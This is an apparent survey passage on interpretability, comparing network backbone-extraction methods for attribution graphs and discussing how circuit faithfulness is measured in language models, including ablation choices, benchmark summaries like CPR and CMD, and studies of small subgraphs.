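Grady, Thiemann and Brockmann (2011), in *Robust classification of salient links in complex networks*, build the high-salience skeleton from shortest routes, with an edge's distance defined as 1 divided by its weight. They find the shortest routes from one node to all the others, which together form a tree, and repeat this for every node. An edge's salience is the fraction of these trees that contain it. In the ten networks they list, almost every edge had a salience close to 0 or close to 1, so the choice of cutoff hardly matters. High-salience edges ranged from 0.84% of the edges in a network of cash flows to 41.9% in a network of scientific collaborations.

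A weak edge can belong to the skeleton if it is some node's best link to the rest of the network. Routes almost as short as the best one don't count. The skeleton can also split into disconnected pieces, because high-salience edges don't have to connect to each other. On the network of 382 airports, Yassin and colleagues found that the skeleton included 91% of the airports but left only 10% of airport pairs with any route between them.

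The metric backbone guarantees connected routes. In *The distance backbone of complex networks*, Simas, Correia and Rocha (2021) keep an edge only if no indirect route between its two ends is shorter. They prove that the remaining edges are enough to find the length of every shortest path in the original network. A removed edge cannot be part of a shortest path, because replacing it with the shorter detour would shorten the path.

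The size of the metric backbone depends on the network, with no setting to adjust. Simas and colleagues measured it for 19 networks, including these:

| Network | Share of edges in the metric backbone |
|---|---|
| Gene regulation in insect gut cells | 1.75% |
| Concepts in Wikipedia | about 2% |
| Contacts in a high school | 8% |
| Human brain regions, coarse and fine maps | 9% and 18% |
| US airports, 2006 | 16% |
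| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 47% |
| Co-authors in network science | 84% |

More than half of the 19 backbones contained at most 20% of the edges. The airport backbone kept every airport with 16% of the routes, whereas the disparity filter at the 0.2 level kept 24% of the routes and still lost 23% of the airports. In *Why the Metric Backbone Preserves Community Structure*, Dreveton, Grossglauser and colleagues (2024) proved that the metric backbone preserves communities in a broad class of random graphs, even though it removes many edges inside dense groups and tends to keep the bridges between them.

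A neural network needs a suitable distance. The strength of a path in an attribution graph is the product of the shares along it, so the natural choice is

distance = −log(strength)

This turns products into sums, so the shortest path is the strongest one. Suppose x has a direct edge to y with strength 0.2 and a two-step route whose edges have strengths 0.6 and 0.5. The two-step route has strength 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is more than 0.2, so the metric backbone drops the direct edge, even though it carried 40% of the two routes' summed strength of 0.5.

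Simas and colleagues mostly use a different distance, 1/strength − 1, which can change which edges remain. With a direct edge of 0.35 and the same two-step route, the logarithm keeps the direct edge because 0.35 is more than the route's 0.3. Their usual formula removes the direct edge because its distance is 1.86, while the route's is 1.67. They also describe a version that multiplies strengths, which gives the same result as the logarithm.

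Even in ordinary networks, the removed edges affect clustering and diffusion, and they provide substitutes when an edge in the backbone fails. Influence in an attribution graph resembles diffusion in that it adds up all the paths, not just the strongest.

### Keeping totals by reweighting

Sampling by effective resistance preserves totals. The method treats each edge as a wire whose conductance is its weight w. The effective resistance R between two nodes is the voltage needed to push one unit of current from one to the other through the whole network. If an edge is the only connection between its two ends, R = 1/w, so wR = 1. Adding a detour that conducts equally well halves R, which lowers wR to 0.5. The product wR therefore measures how hard the edge is to replace.

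Spielman and Srivastava (2008), in *Graph Sparsification by Effective Resistances*, use this product to choose edges at random. *Constant Arboricity Spectral Sparsifiers* (2018) gives the rule for a network with n nodes:

chance of picking edge e on each draw: q_e = w_e R_e / (n − 1)

weight added for each pick, with m draws: w_e / (m q_e)

An edge that is unlikely to be picked therefore gains extra weight if it is picked, to make up for similar edges that are missing. With high probability, the sum of w(z_u − z_v)² over all edges is the same in the sparse graph as in the full graph to within a factor of 1 ± ε, whatever number z is assigned to each node. Here w is the weight of an edge and u and v are its ends. The method needs on the order of n log n/ε² edges. *Graph Sparsification, Spectral Sketches, and Faster Resistance Computation, via Short Cycle Decompositions* (2018) points out that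 each node's total weight also stays within a factor of 1 ± ε.

This makes the method behave very differently from the disparity filter on a node with 100 equal edges. If ten of the edges survive, each becomes roughly ten times as heavy, so the total weight stays about the same. The method doesn't preserve the identity of the individual edges, because which ten survive is partly random.

The guarantee may also require more edges than a model's graph has. The token-level graph described earlier, for a 100-token prompt, has 6,302 nodes and about 5 million edges. For ε = 0.1, n log n/ε² is 5.5 million, even without its constant factor. Allowing an error of 50% reduces this to about 220,000.

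### The same small graph under different rules

The four-node attribution graph from the previous section illustrates the differences. The input x supplies all of f's input, 0.75 of g's and 0.2 of y's. Feature f supplies the other 0.25 of g's input and 0.4 of y's, and g supplies the remaining 0.4 of y's.

| Method | Edges kept, out of 6 | Influence of x on y that remains, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
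| Global threshold at 0.3 | 4 | 0.7 |
| Maximum spanning tree | 3 | 0.3 or 0.4 |
| Disparity filter at 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| High-salience skeleton, cutoff 0.6 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Metric backbone with −log(strength) | 5 | 0.8 |

The tree has two possible results because two edges are tied, and both the tree and the skeleton ignore the direction of the edges. The disparity filter returns nothing because no edge stands out enough at a node with so few connections. The metric backbone drops only the direct edge from x to y, which costs 0.2 of the influence. (The noise-corrected filter needs counts, and resistance sampling gives a different graph each time, so neither is in the table.)

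A graph this small mainly shows how the rules work. But even here, the number of edges a method keeps doesn't determine how much influence remains. Three edges can carry 0.3 or 0.4, depending only on how the tree breaks a tie.

### Applying the filters to a neural network

Unlike passenger numbers, contributions inside a neural network are often negative. The node from the previous section has inputs of +5, −5 and +1. If the disparity filter uses their absolute sizes, none of the three edges passes. If negative weights are set to zero instead, the +5 edge has a share of 5/6. Its p-value is then 0.028 if the zeroed edge still counts toward k, and 0.17 if it doesn't. If it counts, the filter keeps only the +5 edge, and the node's input rises from 1 to 5.

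Negative weights are also a problem for the metric backbone. Suppose a direct edge contributes −0.2 and a detour contributes +0.3, for a total of 0.1. If paths are ranked by absolute strength, the backbone drops the direct edge because the detour is stronger, which raises the total to 0.3. Researchers could build separate backbones for positive and negative contributions, but a path's sign depends on all its edges, and a path made of two negative edges is positive. The guarantee for resistance sampling also assumes nonnegative weights.

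Some methods handle directed graphs more easily than others. The disparity filter has a directed version, and Simas and colleagues note that their approach extends to directed graphs. A spanning tree may connect every node and still contain no forward path from the input to the output. The sampling guarantee covers undirected graphs, and *Graph Sparsification, Spectral Sketches, and Faster Resistance Computation, via Short Cycle Decompositions* treats directed ones as a separate question. A directed metric backbone always includes a strongest path from input to output, but ranking single edges does not guarantee that any path survives. In one of the tests by Hanna and colleagues, removing dead ends from the top 200 edges left none.

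Nonlinear nodes are a more basic obstacle. The earlier block, which returns x − 1 when its total input x is above 1, needs both of its inputs, 1 and 0.5, to return anything above 0. A backbone that keeps only the larger input preserves two thirds of the weight, but the block then returns 0. Freezing the nonlinear parts of a model gives each edge a well-defined weight for one prompt, but the original model can respond differently from the frozen one once edges are removed. Reweighting has the same problem, since ten times the usual activity on one edge may push a node into a range it never normally reaches. Researchers can delete a route from an airport network, but when they remove an edge from a neural network, they must also choose what activity to put in its place.

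The statistical filters need a null model, a description of what the weights would look like by chance, and the wrong one can hide obvious structure. In a guide to the *backbone* software package, Neal (2022) generated a network of 30 people in three groups who attend 75 events. People mostly attended their own group's events, and the weight between two people was the number of events both attended. The disparity filter found no significant edges. A null model based on how many events each person attended, and how many people attended each event, recovered the three groups.

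It's not obvious what "chance" should mean for a neural network. Attribution scores for a single prompt come from a fixed calculation on trained weights, and nothing suggests that a component's inputs resemble random cuts of a stick. It might be more relevant to compare an edge's score with its scores on prompts that don't involve the task. This could adjust for the first-layer components that received large credit on every prompt in the frozen graphs described earlier, much as the noise-corrected filter adjusts for hubs. But an edge with the same score on every prompt may still be essential, because the model may depend on it for everything it does.

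Filters based on different null models also keep different edges. When Yassin and colleagues compared statistical filters on the 382-airport network, only 714 of its roughly 9,700 routes passed all of them. Testing many edges also lets some through by chance. If every one of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges followed the null model, a significance level of 0.05 would still keep about 1,600 of them.

Preserving a graph's structure may not preserve a model's behavior. Studies of backbones usually report the share of nodes, edges or weight that remains, or whether the nodes are still connected. *Extracting Backbones in Weighted Modular Complex Networks* (Ghalmane, Cherifi and colleagues, 2020) instead compared backbones of the *Les Misérables* character network with what readers know of the novel. A small disparity backbone left out the link between Valjean and Javert, the inspector who pursues him.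 The equivalent test for a language model is to run the backbone and look at its predictions.

No published study appears to have run these filters on a language model's computational graph and then measured faithfulness. The closest existing methods are s-Trace, which extracts small subgraphs from language models, and pruning attribution graphs by influence.

### A direct test

A direct test could begin with GPT-2 small on the name and greater-than tasks, where the results can be compared with known circuits. It should also include a larger model and some ordinary text, since a filter might work only on narrow tasks. Every method should start from the same edge scores, such as those from EAP-IG, so that any differences come from the filter. The researchers would keep the signs, convert the absolute scores into shares at each receiving node, and check how uneven those shares are. If most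 nodes score below 2 on the measure from Serrano and colleagues, there are few dominant edges for the disparity filter to find.

Next, each filter would produce backbones of several fixed sizes, perhaps 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of the edges. Coscia and Neffke similarly equalized edge counts so that no method could score better just by keeping more edges. P-values and salience already rank the edges. The metric backbone has only one natural size, but Simas and colleagues also measure how much longer each removed edge is than its best detour, and researchers could add edges back in that order. If a backbone is too large, its edges would need a further ranking, for example by the strength of the best path through each one. The final count should exclude dead ends.

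Computing the filters would take little time. Coscia and Neffke's implementation processed 20 million edges in 82 seconds, and the disparity filter scales similarly. Methods that need all the shortest paths are slower, but a graph of GPT-2 small would have only 158 nodes, which is very small by the standards of network science.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers would apply resample ablation to every edge outside the backbone and compare the output with the full model's, using prompts not used to choose the edges. They should then repeat the test with mean ablation. They should also report the spread across prompts, since a good average could hide complete failures on some prompts.

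A test of the disparity filter needs two baselines: the same number of edges chosen by highest absolute score, and random edges matched to the filter's count in each layer. Judging edges relative to their own node would be useful if the filter did better than the top-scoring edges. If it did no better than the random edges, its p-values would be a poor guide to function.

Resistance sampling would need several random draws, each tested with and without the extra weight on surviving edges. The sampling rule would have to use absolute scores and ignore direction, so its mathematical guarantee would not apply, but the comparison could still be informative. If the metric backbone failed to reproduce the behavior but a reweighted sample of the same size succeeded, that would suggest that the behavior depends on the combined weight of many similar edges, not on the strongest routes alone. The opposite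 result would favor an explanation based on particular routes. If both failed, researchers would still have to find out whether the missing edges mattered or the filters were poor at selecting edges, for instance by comparing the filtered graphs with a circuit of the same size that does reproduce the behavior.

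## Faithfulness: whether the circuit alone reproduces the behavior

Faithfulness is a number for how well a chosen subgraph reproduces the behavior with the remainder ablated. If m is a score for the behavior, averaged over a set of prompts, then

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(all ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(all ablated))

Faithfulness is 1 when a circuit scores the same as the full model and 0 when it scores no better than a model with everything ablated.

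On the name task, m could be the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. Suppose the full model scores 4. Ablating everything leaves the two names equally likely, so the score is 0. A circuit that scores 3.4 then has a faithfulness of 0.85.

Values above 1 are common. A circuit that omits the heads that suppress the correct name could score 5.2, which gives a faithfulness of 1.3. Like a circuit at 0.7, this circuit is missing something the model uses, so 1.3 doesn't mean that it explains 130% of the behavior. A negative value means that the circuit favors the wrong answer more than the fully ablated model does.

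The same faithfulness value can mean different things on different tasks. If the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" and the twin sentence has "key", ablating everything reverses the answer from "are" to "is". If the full model scores 3 and the ablated one scores −3, a circuit with no preference between "are" and "is" has a faithfulness of (0 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 0.5. On the name task, a circuit with no preference has a faithfulness of 0.

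### Choosing a score for the output

The logit difference compares only the right and wrong answers. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, regardless of the other tokens' logits, because softmax divides every token's exponentiated logit by the same total.

Two other measures compare the full distributions. If p(t) is the full model's probability for token t and q(t) is the circuit's, then

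KL divergence = Σ p(t) · ln(p(t)/q(t))

total variation distance = ½ Σ |p(t) − q(t)|

KL divergence and total variation distance are both zero if the circuit and the full model produce identical distributions. KL divergence grows without limit as the circuit's probability for one of the full model's plausible tokens approaches zero. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, and it equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the circuit and the full model give to any set of tokens. The full model's distance from itself is zero, so with either measure the faithfulness formula becomes 1 − d(circuit)/d(all ablated), which can't rise above 1.

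Task accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit picks the right answer, often from a short list of candidates. Answer agreement is the share on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, even if that answer is wrong.

These measures can disagree even in a small example. Suppose the full model gives "Anna" a probability of 0.60, "Tom" 0.10 and all other words together 0.30. For simplicity, suppose also that the other words are a single token, as in the table, and that the fully ablated model gives both names the same probability.

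| | Circuit A | Circuit B | Circuit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities (Anna, Tom, other) | 0.30, 0.05, 0.65 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.69, 0.01, 0.30 |
| Faithfulness by logit difference (1 is best) | **1.00** | 0.51 | 2.36 |
| KL divergence (0 is best) | 0.25 | **0.04** | 0.15 |
| Total variation distance (0 is best) | 0.35 | 0.10 | **0.09** |
| Prefers Anna to Tom | yes | yes | yes |

Each of the first three measures selects a different circuit, and all three circuits have the same accuracy. Circuit A has the right ratio between the names' probabilities but has lost most of the probability that a name comes next. Circuit C gives Tom far too low a probability, which barely affects the total variation distance because Tom was unlikely anyway.

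Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, retested the hand-built name circuit in GPT-2 small using mean ablation. Its faithfulness by logit difference was 0.956. The circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. The model made so few mistakes that they hardly affected the average.

### Faithfulness at every size

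A circuit's faithfulness also depends on its size. The benchmark behind the earlier comparison of scoring methods, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB, 2025), therefore uses circuits containing between 0.1% and 50% of the graph. Plotting faithfulness against the share k of the graph gives a curve f(k), and the benchmark summarizes it in two ways:

CPR = the area under the curve, ∫ f(k) dk

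CMD = the area between the curve and 1, ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR is the integrated circuit performance ratio, and higher is better. CMD is the integrated circuit-model distance, and 0 is best. The gaps in the earlier comparison are CMD values. If faithfulness is 0.5 over half of the range and 1.5 over the other half, CPR is 1, which looks perfect, but CMD is 0.5. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) recommend CPR for finding components that make the model perform well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task. CMD therefore comes closer to measuring how much of a behavior a circuit explains.

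*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes methods for correctly including strong negative components. The objection is reasonable if the goal is to rank components by importance. But a circuit that includes negative components without enough of the components they counteract does behave differently from the model.

In Arad and colleagues' results from late 2025, the best CMD values for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were 0.01 on the name task, 0.00 on arithmetic, 0.09 on simple multiple-choice questions, and 0.11 and 0.18 on easier and harder school science questions. Random rankings scored 0.74 or 0.75, so the best methods do find useful edges, though they do worse on the more varied tasks.

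These numbers reflect little about the faithfulness of very small circuits. Both summaries use a linear scale for size, so circuits with less than 1% of the graph account for only 1% of the result. If a method's circuits had zero faithfulness up to 1% of the graph and matched the model perfectly from 2% onward, its CMD would be only about 0.014, assuming straight lines between the tested sizes.

A circuit can also get a high CPR by overshooting the model's behavior. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns a single ranking of components by gradient descent. Each training step picks a random circuit size, ablates the components ranked below the cutoff and adjusts the ranking to preserve the behavior. The method leads the benchmark's leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. An exact match with the full model at every size would give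 a CPR of 1, so many of these circuits must prefer the right answer far more strongly than the model does.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, confirmed this on the benchmark's public test data. They compared the released Matryoshka circuits with their own method, which scores groups of components together, on twelve combinations of model and task. The Matryoshka circuits had higher CPR mostly because they overshot. Their CMD averaged about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for the group-based method. The random rankings in the 2025 results had lower CMD values than the Matryoshka circuits, around 0.7, although those rankings were of edges and this comparison ranked whole components.

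The Matryoshka method did find small circuits that could do the task, as its faithfulness curve rose earlier than the group-based method's. Arora and colleagues acknowledge the flaws of CPR and add a measure called compactness, which averages the share of correct choices over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. On this measure, their method beats or comes close to integrated gradients, depending on the type of component.

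Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a similar summary that averages faithfulness on a logarithmic scale and counts any value above 1 as 1. They compare two series of circuits for subject-verb agreement. The first recovers the behavior from the smallest sizes onward, while the second has zero faithfulness until it includes about 1% of the components, then overshoots. The second series has a slightly better CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and CMD (0.05 against 0.06), but the first does better on the new summary (0.76 against 0.59). Because of the cap, however, a circuit with a faithfulness of 3 counts the same as one that matches the model. Publishing the whole curve would avoid having to choose a single summary.

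### How the ablation method changes the result

In 2024, researchers became much more aware of how sensitive these scores are to the details of the test. The original evaluation of the name circuit reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders repeated the test with small changes. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score, and ablating at every token position lowered it. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which kept specific edges at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

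The faithfulness score also depended on whether averaging or division came first. The original study averaged the logit differences and then took the ratio. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 2/2.05, or 98%. The average of the two ratios is (75% + 1,000%)/2, or about 540%, because the second ratio divides by a number close to zero. On the real data, taking the ratios first also gave much higher scores.

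The same study used toy transformers compiled from short programs, whose mechanisms are known exactly. One of them computes the share of characters so far that are "x", and one of its edges carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the positional information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact. In earlier tests, search algorithms were marked wrong for leaving out such edges, even though they used resample ablation. When the researchers used the same ablation to determine the correct circuit and to search for it, all three algorithms they tested recovered the circuits perfectly. They concluded that the choice of ablation helps define the task.

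Later work made the results easier to compare but didn't remove the dependence. MIB fixes the twin input for each prompt, so every method on the leaderboard faces the same test. Other researchers introduced optimal ablation, which learns constant replacement values that keep the output as close as possible to the full model's. Zhang and colleagues report results for three types of ablation:

| Circuit for the name task | Mean ablation | Resample ablation | Optimal ablation |
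|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

Edge Pruning is an automated method that learns which edges to keep. The researchers chose the size of its circuits by their faithfulness under resampling, where the circuits look almost perfect. With mean ablation, the same circuits overshoot the full model by nearly half. A faithfulness score should therefore be reported with its ablation method.

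### Why overlap is a poor substitute

Researchers once judged new methods mainly by whether they found the same components as a published circuit. Hanna and colleagues tested whether this overlap predicts faithfulness. For each of nine tasks, they took the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and ran it on the other tasks. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of nodes in both divided by the number in at least one.

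Across all pairs, node overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86. Much of this correlation comes from circuits with almost nothing in common, which rarely work on each other's tasks. Moderate overlap was a much weaker guide to faithfulness. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a category (such as "gems" for diamonds) had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it work on other tasks. Overlap also counts every component equally, although losing one essential edge can disable a circuit.

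MIB therefore ranks methods on these language models by faithfulness. One test in *IBCircuit* (2026) still measures overlap, treating published circuits as the correct answer and counting how many of their nodes each method finds. That works only if the published circuits are good. On the task of completing descriptions of Python functions, a 2026 study found that the published circuit agreed with the model on only 34% of test prompts. Circuits of the same size from three automated methods did slightly better on average, so a method that copied the published circuit exactly would have scored perfectly on overlap while agreeing with the model less often than that average.

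### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether faithfulness is a reliable guide by comparing pairs of equal-sized circuits and checking whether the more faithful circuit also reproduces the model's answers better on new prompts. The comparisons cover four language-model tasks with published circuits (names, greater-than, Python descriptions and acronyms) and ten tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small models, each trained to contain a known mechanism.

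To keep the test independent of any search method, they made circuits by replacing some of the reference circuit's components with the same number from outside it. They replaced between one component and 75% of the circuit, with 30 random versions at each level where possible. They measured faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts, using resample, mean or zero ablation. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often the circuit's answer agreed with the intact model's, always using resample ablation. For the greater-than task, they counted valid answers instead. A misranking is a pair of circuits in which the one with higher measured faithfulness does worse on this second test.

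Under resample ablation, faithfulness misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits on the four language-model tasks, and between 0.7% and 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks. Other types of ablation could be much worse. Zero ablation raised the misranking rate for greater-than from 4.4% to 53.4%, about the same as random guessing. But when the name circuit was compared with its edited versions, mean ablation was worse than zero ablation, with 33.9% of the pairs misranked compared to 3.9%.

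Misranking was more frequent among circuits from real search methods. The researchers ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns a set of edges by optimization, with 30 random seeds per task. They then compared circuits from the same method. On the language-model tasks, the misranking rates under resampling were:

| Method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
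| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points |

The loss is the number of percentage points by which the higher-scoring circuit reproduced the model's answers less often. These losses are small, so the rates make the result look worse than it is. On the name task, each circuit gives 300 answers (100 prompts with three replacement inputs each), so one point is three answers. Some of these pairs may be in the wrong order only because of the choice of test prompts. KL divergence and answer agreement also measure different things, since a small change in probability can flip a close decision while a larger one elsewhere changes no answer.

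Not all misrankings were close calls. Among the edited circuits for the language-model tasks, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings under resampling had a loss of at least five points, as did 10,607 of the 16,234 under zero ablation. Misranking was also about as common with other output scores. On circuits from the search methods, the rates under resampling were 16.4% for logit difference and 17.6% for probability difference, compared with 18.0% for KL divergence.

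Geng and colleagues call their explanation context distortion. The components in a circuit receive some of their inputs from the rest of the model. Ablation replaces those inputs, so the components operate under conditions that might never occur in the intact model. A circuit can then score well because it happens to tolerate the replacements. For example, a component in one circuit might need a signal about sentence position from the rest of the model, while a less useful component in another circuit works without it.

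They tested this on 100 misranked pairs with a loss of at least 0.5 points, excluding pairs whose order was wrong on only one set of prompts. For each pair, they restored the intact model's signals on some of the edges outside the circuits and left the circuits unchanged. They tried up to 50 random selections of edges, then checked the successful ones on the second set of prompts. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness on both sets. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups of edges, typically those entering a single component.

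This is good evidence that the context can decide which circuit scores higher. It is weaker evidence that context distortion caused all 96 errors, because a search with 50 attempts might also find ways to reverse correct rankings. The restored signals can also contain part of the answer, so the researchers don't propose restoration as a new way to measure faithfulness. Their test of the model's answers also uses resample ablation, so "better" only means better at reproducing the intact model's answers while the rest of the model still receives activity from another prompt.

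### Outputs, mechanisms and new inputs

A high faithfulness score is direct evidence that the circuit's outputs are similar to the model's on the tested prompts, under one measure and one kind of ablation. If the score is a ratio of averages, it is evidence only of similarity on average. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, the middle half of the per-prompt scores for the name circuit spanned up to 50 percentage points.

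Reproducing the model's behavior isn't enough to show that a circuit is the mechanism the model uses. On each of the ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits that EAP-IG found agreed with the intact model, on average, at least as often as the known mechanism did. On one task, they agreed on 100% of answers while the known mechanism agreed on 97.8%. These circuits had the same number of edges as the known mechanism and may include most of it, but researchers can't tell from the outputs alone. A faithful circuit might also be only one of several routes that can produce the behavior. Researchers can check for this by ablating the circuit.

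How well a circuit matches the model on new inputs depends on how much they differ from the inputs used to find it. MIB's private test for the name task uses names and objects that don't appear in its public data, but the sentences follow the same pattern. A good score there shows that the circuit hasn't just adapted to particular words. Hanna and colleagues made a larger change by testing circuits on tasks other than the ones they were found on. The greater-than circuit for years also worked well on price ranges and rising sequences of numbers, which suggests that it captures a somewhat general way of comparing numbers. But the capitals circuit kept little of its faithfulness on the categories task, even though both tasks require the model to recall a property of a word.

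## How much small subgraphs reproduce

Most faithfulness scores so far come from narrow tasks, in which a model chooses between a few answers. A model's behavior on ordinary text is harder to reproduce because many next words are plausible and there is no matched sentence from which to take activations for the parts left out of the subgraph. Researchers have measured small subgraphs on both, but they count size in different units (edges, learned features, neurons or single weights) and define "explained" differently.

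### Ordinary text

s-Trace, the method of Kervadec and colleagues, extracts a subgraph with a chosen share of the edges in a model's token-level graph. The full model runs once, and each edge gets the score

score of edge e = ‖v_e‖ / (sum of ‖v‖ over all edges into the same node)

where v_e is the vector that the edge adds to the node.

The search starts at the node that produces the prediction and lists the edges entering it. It keeps the highest-scoring edge on the list, then adds the edges entering the node that edge comes from. It repeats these steps, always choosing from the whole list, until it has used up its budget. It compares scores from different nodes directly, so an edge that supplies 60% of a minor node ranks above one that supplies 5% of the final node.

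For the same number of edges, ranking by vector size gave lower errors than Ferrando and Voita's ranking by closeness to the sum, even though large vectors can cancel each other out.

Kervadec and colleagues tested ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on about 5,000 Wikipedia passages, each one or two sentences long. For each passage, they extracted subgraphs of 26 sizes, set all edges outside each subgraph to zero, and compared its next-token probabilities with the full model's.

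| Share of edges kept | What the subgraph recovers |
|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | very little |
| About 0.1% | the most likely token |
| About 1% | the top 40 to 60% of the probability mass |
| Above 1% | slow gains, with about ten times as many edges needed to go much beyond 60% |

The "top 40%" consists of the most likely tokens, counted from the top until their probabilities add up to 40%.

These subgraphs contain more of the model's computation than the percentages suggest. For a 50-token prompt, roughly the length of these passages, the graph of a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 1.27 million edges. Over 99% of them are attention links, and only 1,551 are MLP edges. In the 0.1% subgraphs of one model, Qwen3-14B, about half of the edges were attention links, 30% carried the stream forward unchanged, and 20% were MLP edges. With the same mix, a 0.1% subgraph of the example would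 include only one in 2,000 attention links but about 250 MLP edges, a sixth of the total. Each MLP edge contains thousands of neurons.

Every path from an embedding to the output of this model has 64 edges, two per layer. The smallest budget in the study, 0.001%, allows only 13 edges, so a subgraph of that size can't contain a complete path. Subgraphs below 0.01% consisted almost entirely of edges from the last layers, and edges from early layers appeared just as the error began to fall. Part of the steep improvement between 0.01% and 1% may therefore come from the search reaching the input.

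Different passages used many of the same components. At 0.1%, two random passages shared about half of the components that either used. In Qwen3-14B, the most frequent 20% of components accounted for 80% of the edges. The model probably needs many of these components for almost any prediction, so they explain little about why it produced one particular word.

Some predictions need more edges than others. To measure this, Kervadec and colleagues plotted error against subgraph size for each passage and took the area under the curve, which is larger if the error falls slowly. The area had an average correlation of 0.22 with the uncertainty of the full model's prediction, ranging from 0.04 to 0.37 across models. It correlated more consistently with the frequency of the model's most likely next word, at between −0.45 and −0.22, so predictions of rare words tended to need larger subgraphs. The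 researchers suggest that small subgraphs mostly capture shallow statistics, such as how common each word is.

Their baseline was the same search with random scores, except that it always took MLP edges and the edges that carry the stream forward before any attention links. s-Trace had lower errors at every size. They also reversed the test by zeroing only the attention and MLP edges inside the subgraph. From about 0.01% upward, this caused very large errors, so the chosen edges do matter. (Zeroing hundreds of MLP steps might do similar damage wherever they were.)

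These sizes are upper limits, because a better search might find smaller subgraphs that work equally well. Zero ablation probably raises them further, because the subgraph must use some of its edges to keep constant signals. The researchers left mean ablation for future work because it is technically difficult in such a fine-grained graph. For a 13-billion-parameter model, they estimate that even the simpler tests take about six days on one GPU to find all the subgraphs and 66 days to run them.

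### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues prune each prompt's attribution graph in two steps. They first use the influence matrix to score each node's influence on the output, then keep the most influential nodes until these account for 80% of the total. Next, they recompute influence in the smaller graph and score each edge:

edge score = share of the target's input × the target's influence on the output

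One of the two pruning steps keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total score. Together, the steps typically leave 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

The 80% refers to the summed influence of the nodes, so the surviving paths may carry a smaller share. In the four-node graph from earlier, x has an influence of 1 on y, f has 0.5 and g has 0.4, which add up to 1.9. Keeping x and f preserves 1.5/1.9, or 79%, so a threshold of 80% removes g. This also removes the paths through g, which carried 0.4 of the influence of x on y, and leaves 0.6.

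Ameisen and colleagues grade graphs with two other scores. Both count error nodes as unexplained, along with any nodes that pruning has removed. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the input tokens and travels entirely through features. The graph completeness score is an average over the nodes t:

graph completeness = Σ influence(t) × explained share of t's input / Σ influence(t)

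If every node gets 80% of its input from tokens or features and 20% from error nodes, the graph completeness score is 0.8 however long the paths are. The replacement score falls as paths get longer, because each edge multiplies it by 0.8. It is 0.8² = 0.64 if all paths have two edges and 0.8⁴ = 0.41 if they have four. Scores from real graphs show a similar pattern. On a prompt that the model completes with "telephone", a graph built from cross-layer transcoders had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, which produce longer paths, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

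Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph to four sizes. The prompt was "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

| Nodes kept | Graph completeness score | Average gain per added node |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 | 0.021 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| 137 | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| 236 | 0.87 | 0.0004 |

The first 27 nodes account for two thirds of the score that 236 nodes reach. The last 99 add only 0.04 in total, leaving a gap of 0.13.

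The default graph's score of 0.70 comes from adding up weights in the graph, so it doesn't mean that the 55 nodes alone would produce "SG" on 70% of attempts, or with 70% of its usual probability. The replacement model tests behavior more directly because it runs on features, with no error nodes to correct it. The 50% next-token match described earlier came from the largest replacement model for the 18-layer model, which had 10 million features. The researchers used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, because very predictable words would have made the test too easy. The match rate on all text could therefore be quite different.

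A larger model was harder to reconstruct. The features had an average normalized error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model, with 88 active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, the error was 21.7%, even with 30 million features and 235 active per token.

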